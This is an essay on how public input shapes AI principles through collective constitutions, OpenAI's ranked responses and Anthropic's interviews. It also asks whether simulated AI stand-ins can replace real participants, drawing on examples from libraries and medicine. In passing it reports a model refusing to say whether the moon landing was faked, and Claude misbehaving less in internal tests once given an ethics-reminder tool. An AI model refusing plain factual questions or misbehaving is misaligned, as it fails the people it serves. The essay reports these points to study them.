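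The researchers compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people, 41 preferred the new set for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But the new set also drew on the general statements, which the earlier method did not use and which more often mentioned safety and fairness. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new set. People may therefore have preferred it for the extra subjects, so the comparison can't show how much the reasons helped. When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, they showed little preference for either set.

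Bell and colleagues warn that their scores aren't votes, because nobody who supplied the material has seen the principles. They recommend asking the people affected to discuss and ratify a set of principles before anyone uses it.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 proposals, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive proposals and requests that training couldn't satisfy, such as for the AI to report crimes. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

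A program divided the voters into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement by

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

Suppose the groups are the same size. If 99 percent of one group and 63 percent of the other agree with a statement, it has 81 percent support overall but scores only 0.62. A statement that 80 percent of each group supports scores 0.64 and ranks higher. Like the Nash product, this score favours options that leave no side out. But it multiplies shares of people instead of utilities, so it doesn't distinguish a group that mildly dislikes a rule from one that the rule would seriously harm.

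The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.72. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which made training and comparison easier. Another cutoff would have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

### OpenAI's ranked responses

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses instead of voting on rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the responses and wrote some of their own.

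A language model then ranked the same responses by following the Model Spec, and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate the Model Spec's popularity. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had previously trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement could come from that training instead of the document.

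OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a model proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, no researcher could read a million people's answers this way.

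Like any others, these rankings don't show how strongly anyone preferred one response to another. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so they could say they wanted a model to write erotica, for example, without having to weigh that against children's safety.

### A company interviewing its own users

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people say about AI. In the December interviews, it chose who to invite and what to ask, used its own model to ask the questions and sort the answers, and decided what to publish. This can distort the results even without any dishonesty. People who dislike Claude are less likely to have an account, and some who do have one may be polite when Claude asks them about AI. Anthropic reports that 81 percent of participants said AI had taken a step towards their vision, but these were people who already found Claude useful enough to keep using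 it.

Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that asking about hopes before concerns may have made people dwell on the positive. It argues that question order can't explain why the same people often saw both a benefit and the matching harm, because the size of this overlap varied between topics. This only partly answers the concern, because question order could affect some topics more than others.

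The published results include plenty of criticism. Some participants described losing their jobs to AI, and one said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family. In the survey, only 15 percent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, a smaller share than for any other institution listed. A company that wanted only flattering results would probably have left these out.

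To protect participants' privacy, Anthropic told them how it would use their answers, separated the answers from their identities before researchers read them, and checked quotes for personal details. These steps may help people speak freely, but they can't correct a biased question. Under the terms for the December interviews, Anthropic could also use the answers to improve its models, and Claude could draw on people's earlier conversations if they had turned on its memory feature. Using those conversations might lead to better follow-up questions, but it would also make the interviews harder to compare.

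Letting outsiders check the work is a better safeguard against bias. Anthropic released the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews, with participants' consent, so anyone can sort them again with another model or by hand. Anthropic says it may share material from interviews after March 23, 2026, with outside researchers and journalists, depending on participants' choices.

In a separate pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study data on how people use Claude and publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and the risk of misuse. The pilot did not cover the interviews. Similar terms for the interviews would do more to resolve the conflict, especially if the researchers could also write the questions and randomly assign some people to a human interviewer or another company's model.

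### What the input changed

| Input | Documented effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's early pilot studies | Some changes to the Model Spec of February 2025 |
| OpenAI's ranked responses | Some changes accepted for a later Model Spec |
| Votes in *Collective Constitutional AI* | A research model trained on the public's principles |
| Reasons and statements in *Beyond Preferences* | A small research model trained on the resulting principles |
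| Anthropic's 80,508 interviews | A general influence on how it builds Claude, with no particular change named |
| Anthropic Public Record | No change to a model named |

OpenAI has the clearest record of public input changing a company's governing document. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some changes to the document. After the later study of ranked responses, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to the AI news site LLMBase, OpenAI clarified a rule on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a decision on erotica. OpenAI's staff weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants hadn't considered. They didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they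 had meant.

The research models give better evidence that changing the principles changes behaviour. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked if the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues, the model trained on the new principles made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its responses to hostile prompts, compared with 37 percent for the model trained on principles inferred from choices alone.

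Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions that people, not chatbots, held with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less with the tool in several internal tests, but the researchers don't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

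Anthropic says that insights from its interview studies, including the 80,508 interviews, help shape how it builds Claude. That could be true even if no sentence in the constitution came from them, but nobody outside the company can check. McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that employees still write most of these constitutions, with some outside consultation. A company could make public influence easier to verify by publishing each proposed change with the answers that prompted it, the strength of feeling on each side, and its reason for accepting or rejecting it.

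## Whether simulated voices can stand in for real participation

Consulting the public takes time and money, even when a chatbot conducts the interviews. A company or a library could avoid most of this work by having a model answer in the public's place. But even if the model predicted Ben's numbers perfectly, he could still object that the library never asked him.

How serious that objection is depends on what the simulated answers are for. The library could use them in three ways:

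- **Rehearsal.** Staff try out the interview on simulated users before inviting anyone. None of the simulated answers count towards the decision.
- **An added voice.** The library interviews everyone it can, then adds simulated rows for people it can't interview, such as toddlers.
- **Replacement.** The library simulates Ana, Ben and Chen, who could all have answered, and interviews nobody.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that replace human participants in research and product development with language models. Speed or scale came up in 14 of the 16, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harm in six. Speed and low cost mainly help the organisers, but supporters of simulation also make arguments about the people affected.

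### The case for simulation

People have little time for collective decisions. Citizens choose only occasionally, and mostly between representatives or bundles of policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* proposes personal "digital twins" that could express someone's preferences in much finer detail. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that AI tools for summarising thousands of opinions don't solve the time problem, because people still have to read, write and come back. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) oppose most uses of simulated voters, but even they think voters' unwillingness to spend hours deliberating is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of people to lead the discussions.

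The people who turn up are often unrepresentative. A library meeting on a weekday afternoon will attract retired people but few working parents. The library can partly correct for this without a simulation by giving more weight to the answers of the working parents who came. If none came, it has no answers to weight, and a simulation becomes more attractive.

Some of the people affected can't speak for themselves at all, and leaving them out isn't neutral. Under the sum rule, leaving someone out has the same effect as recording that they are indifferent. Suppose a woman who sleeps rough values direct answers (A) 4 points more than answers with a warning (B). If the library leaves her out, its estimate of that gap is 0, which is wrong by 4 points. In general, if g is the true gap and e is the estimate, a simulation improves on silence when

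|e − g| < |g|.

For her, any estimate between 0 and 8 is an improvement. An estimate that she prefers B is worse than leaving her out.

This argument is strongest for people with a lot at stake. Chen's gap in the table, by contrast, is only 1 point. If that is the true gap, an estimate has to fall between 0 and 2 to be more accurate than leaving Chen out, which amounts to assuming a gap of 0. Simulations based on demographics can easily miss a single rating by 2.5 points.

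Of these arguments, only the lack of time supports replacing Ana and Ben, and it is fairly weak when an interview takes ten minutes. The others support adding voices that would otherwise be missing. A rehearsal needs much less justification, because the simulated answers only have to be realistic enough to expose a confusing question. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly accepts language models as a complement to human research participants but not as a replacement.

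### Nobody chose the stand-in

Agnew and colleagues draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who held that representing people means serving their interests while staying responsive to them. A simulation of Chen might meet the first condition by predicting Chen's answers correctly. But if Chen turns against the assistant next week after a bad experience with a chatbot, the simulation will keep giving the same answers.

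Chen didn't choose this representative and can't dismiss it. People who take part in a project can also withhold information, complain or leave. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing them with a model takes away these powers and gives developers more control. A simulated participant also won't report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist.

One defence of simulated voices is that human representatives are not very responsive either. Lazar and Manuali concede that AI agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. Another is that toddlers don't choose their representatives, so they would have no say at all if every stand-in had to be authorised by the person it represents.

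The reply about toddlers is a convincing argument for adding a simulated voice, provided that a parent or a named member of staff takes responsibility for the numbers and can be challenged about them. It doesn't justify replacing Ana, because the library could have asked her. The objection hardly applies to a rehearsal, which doesn't represent anyone.

People who can speak could also authorise their own stand-ins. Low and colleagues tested this on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as the group's shared position, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw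 anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

In principle, this meets much of the objection, but few people used the controls. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but some evidence suggests that the agents' opinions reflected their users poorly. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive.

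Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more unusual views. Still, a right to correct a stand-in is a weak safeguard if hardly anyone checks what it has written. Low and colleagues also found that edits didn't show whether the agent had been wrong or the user had changed their mind. Correcting one opinion didn't correct similar ones the agent had already submitted elsewhere.

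### What people get from taking part

Lazar and Manuali judge AI projects by six benefits of democracy. Democracy treats people as equals, gives them control over those in power, and lets them practise being good citizens. It also gives the losers a reason to accept the result, lets people change their minds by engaging with each other, and draws on what many different people know.

A faithful stand-in might preserve people's equality and some of their control, but it can't practise citizenship for Ben. If two programs replace Ana and Ben in a discussion, the two people learn nothing about each other. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing an issue from an opponent's side is valuable apart from any improvement in the decision.

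Pooling what people know also depends on their making different mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, shows why. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 votes come from one model and share the same errors, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. Real simulations fall between these extremes, and the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that simulated voters' errors may be far from independent.

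The reply is that most people don't take part anyway, so a stand-in takes nothing away from them. Low and colleagues add that users may change their minds when they read what the agents agreed on, though the site has no way to measure this. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a government uses force than when people choose rules for a chatbot, and the library's decision is closer to the chatbot case.

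This is a good argument for adding simulated voices, but not for replacing real participants with them, because replacement also excludes people who would have come. Even an added voice does harm if the library stops looking for the woman who sleeps rough because it already has a simulated response for her.

### Who controls the options

A group that writes a shared statement doesn't have to choose from the organisers' list, which can weaken the organisers' control over the agenda. But Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this approach can also give control to the model that writes the statement. If the library asks a model for a statement that is fair to everyone, the result depends on how the model interprets fairness and which parts of people's opinions it keeps. People can vote, but only on the drafts the model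 produced.

An experiment by Low and colleagues gives some idea of how much control the model gains, which Blair and Larson don't measure. They had one model write a consensus statement from the same opinions twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked it to be specific. Two other models rated how easily a policymaker could act on the statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The specific prompt raised one rater's average from 1.8 to 3.9 and the other's from 1.4 to 2.9.

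The two judge models disagreed about which version represented people better. Comparing the versions from each user's point of view, GPT-5.4 mini chose the specific one in 26 percent of its clear verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 87 percent. The test covered only ten discussions, but it suggests that whoever chooses the prompt and the judge can strongly influence what counts as the group's view.

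Blair and Larson's remedy is to build fairness into the writing. Each person has their own language model, prompted or trained with their opinion. A program explores possible statements a few words at a time and scores each one by how likely each person's model would be to write it. It then looks for the statement with the best score for the least satisfied person. In their example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear:

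| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The diverse portfolio wins because its lower score is higher than the lower score of any other option. Blair and Larson report that the method produced statements that suited the least satisfied person better than those from other methods. The method also makes the fairness rule explicit, so people can argue about it. But a language model can still propose the words, and other language models stand in for the people. The scores also measure how likely a model is to write a sentence, not how much a person cares about its content.

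Even a rehearsal with simulated users can affect which topics the real interviews cover. If none of the simulated users mentions privacy, staff may cut the question about it, and real users will then not be asked. Agnew and colleagues note, for example, that a model trained on data from before 2018 would not have predicted the change in social media users' privacy concerns after March of that year. The library should therefore also try its interview on a few real people before settling the questions.

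### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Hospitals have long made decisions for people they can't ask. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she has hardly recovered and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

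In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient who can't are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others ought to follow that decision.

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations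 only seem to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* breaks down the 68 percent. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 79 percent of the time for the patient's current state of health, but only 58 percent of the time for dementia, where surrogates are especially likely to be needed. Changes in patients' wishes also limit how accurate any prediction can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

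A simple rule that uses no information about a patient's own values can predict treatment choices as accurately as relatives acting as surrogates. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same situations, which were easier to predict than average.

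Critics object that such a rule treats S as a typical member of the population. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor, a language model trained on material such as her emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how strong these preferences are. Relatives and doctors would treat the estimate as one more piece of evidence.

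*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had not finished or formally tested a prototype by April 2026. The nearest working system, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland instead of a language model. It was up to 70.6 percent accurate at predicting whether people would want resuscitation, and did better than their partners.

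Earp and colleagues hope that language models will do much better than most relatives, and cite the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues, which reached about 85 percent. But that figure is normalised to allow for people's own inconsistency, and the relatives' 68 percent is not. In the current version of Park's study, the simulations matched about 69 percent of people's actual answers. Even this comparison is rough, because survey questions often have more than two possible answers, which makes them harder to predict, so it doesn't show that the simulations would predict a patient's choices better than the family would.

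The 2026 paper answers many other objections, including these:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| People show a polished version of themselves online. | They may also do this when they plan their care with a doctor. The model can use interviews and questionnaires instead. |
| A model can't understand a patient's reasons. | Relatives can report a wish correctly without knowing the reason for it. |
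| The money would be better spent on helping people write instructions in advance. | Decades of effort have had limited success. The predictor could also draft instructions for people to correct while they are well. |
| Relatives may feel they have to argue against the prediction. | Doctors already expect relatives to give reasons, and families could choose not to use it. |

The last reply is the least convincing, because once a hospital offers the predictor, a husband who refuses to look at its prediction may seem to be hiding something.

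Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes a more basic objection. If S's messages show what she wanted, her family can read them and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model's answer will be based on what people in general want but will still sound personal. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and quote them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

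In an intermediate case, many weak hints about risk and independence add up to a useful prediction, although none is conclusive alone. But a family would find it hard to tell such a prediction from a generic guess, so showing them the original statements still seems better. Similarly, the library could put Ben's own words beside each of his numbers.

Patients seem to care more about getting the right decision than about who makes it. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know the patient's wishes. Doctors may be harder to persuade. The same paper cites a German study in which anaesthetists and internists were hesitant about AI predictions because they couldn't see the reasons behind them and feared losing sight of the individual.

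### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison holds best for a library user with advanced dementia. Nobody can ask this person, someone has to decide, and relatives make mistakes too. Unlike a toddler, this person also once had views that a model could try to predict.

The case for predicting what patients would want does not support replacing people who can answer, because a doctor would ask a patient who is awake and able to talk rather than consult a predictor.

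A collective decision differs from S's case, even when someone can't be asked. S's treatment is mainly her own concern, so knowing what she would have chosen would largely settle the matter. Chen's preference is only one of several, and a mistake in estimating it changes what Ana and Ben get. If A wins because of Chen's row, Ben can fairly ask why he should accept a result that depends on a model's guess about someone else. Lazar and Manuali consider this problem decisive. They think that people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is simple, open and easy to challenge, such as a majority vote, and that language models can't provide one.

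The problem gets worse when a model makes predictions about many people. A family and a doctor can spend an hour questioning one prediction about S, but nobody will do that for each of 300 library users. If the model makes the same mistake about all of them, that mistake could decide the result without anyone noticing.

### Conditions for acceptable use

Both debates have produced conditions for using a stand-in, and Habermolt has tried several of them:

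| Condition | In the library | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask users if they want a stand-in and what information it may use | Habermolt users set up their own agents. Earp and colleagues propose asking patients in advance. |
| Disclosure | Mark every simulated row, and publish the result with and without them | Habermolt presents opinions openly as the work of agents. |
| Correction and withdrawal | Let users see, change or delete what the model says for them | Habermolt allows this, but few people do it. |
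| Limited weight | Stop simulated rows from deciding the result | Earp and colleagues would let patients set the predictor's weight against their relatives'. Habermolt counts every agent's ranking in full. |
| Real participation in binding decisions | Interview people before making the final choice | Ordinary votes and citizens' assemblies already do this. |

Agnew and colleagues would first ask the people affected whether they want to give up their role at all. Some may be glad to. A parent with two jobs might happily let an agent deal with the library's opening hours but want to speak in person about its closure.

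Consent is more meaningful if people see what they are agreeing to. The idea of drafting medical instructions for patients to correct would work here too. The library could show Ben the model's predictions for a few options he hasn't discussed and let him correct them before he decides whether to rely on the model. This should catch more mistakes than a weekly email about opinions the agent has already submitted. His permission should also expire, since both he and the assistant will change.

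Limiting the weight of simulated rows may not stop them from determining the result. Suppose the library counts Chen's simulated row at half weight. Ana's and Ben's numbers give A and B 11 points each, so the totals become 14 for A and 13.5 for B, and A still wins. Because the real users are tied, A would win at any weight above zero.

A better limit would apply to the result. The library would calculate the winner with and without the simulated rows, and if the winner changed, it would have to consult more people before deciding. Under the sum rule, the winner does change, so the library would have to phone Chen. Under the Nash product rule, B wins either way, so the call could wait. The library can't consult toddlers by phone, so if their rows changed the winner, a parent or a children's librarian would have to defend the numbers in front of the other users.
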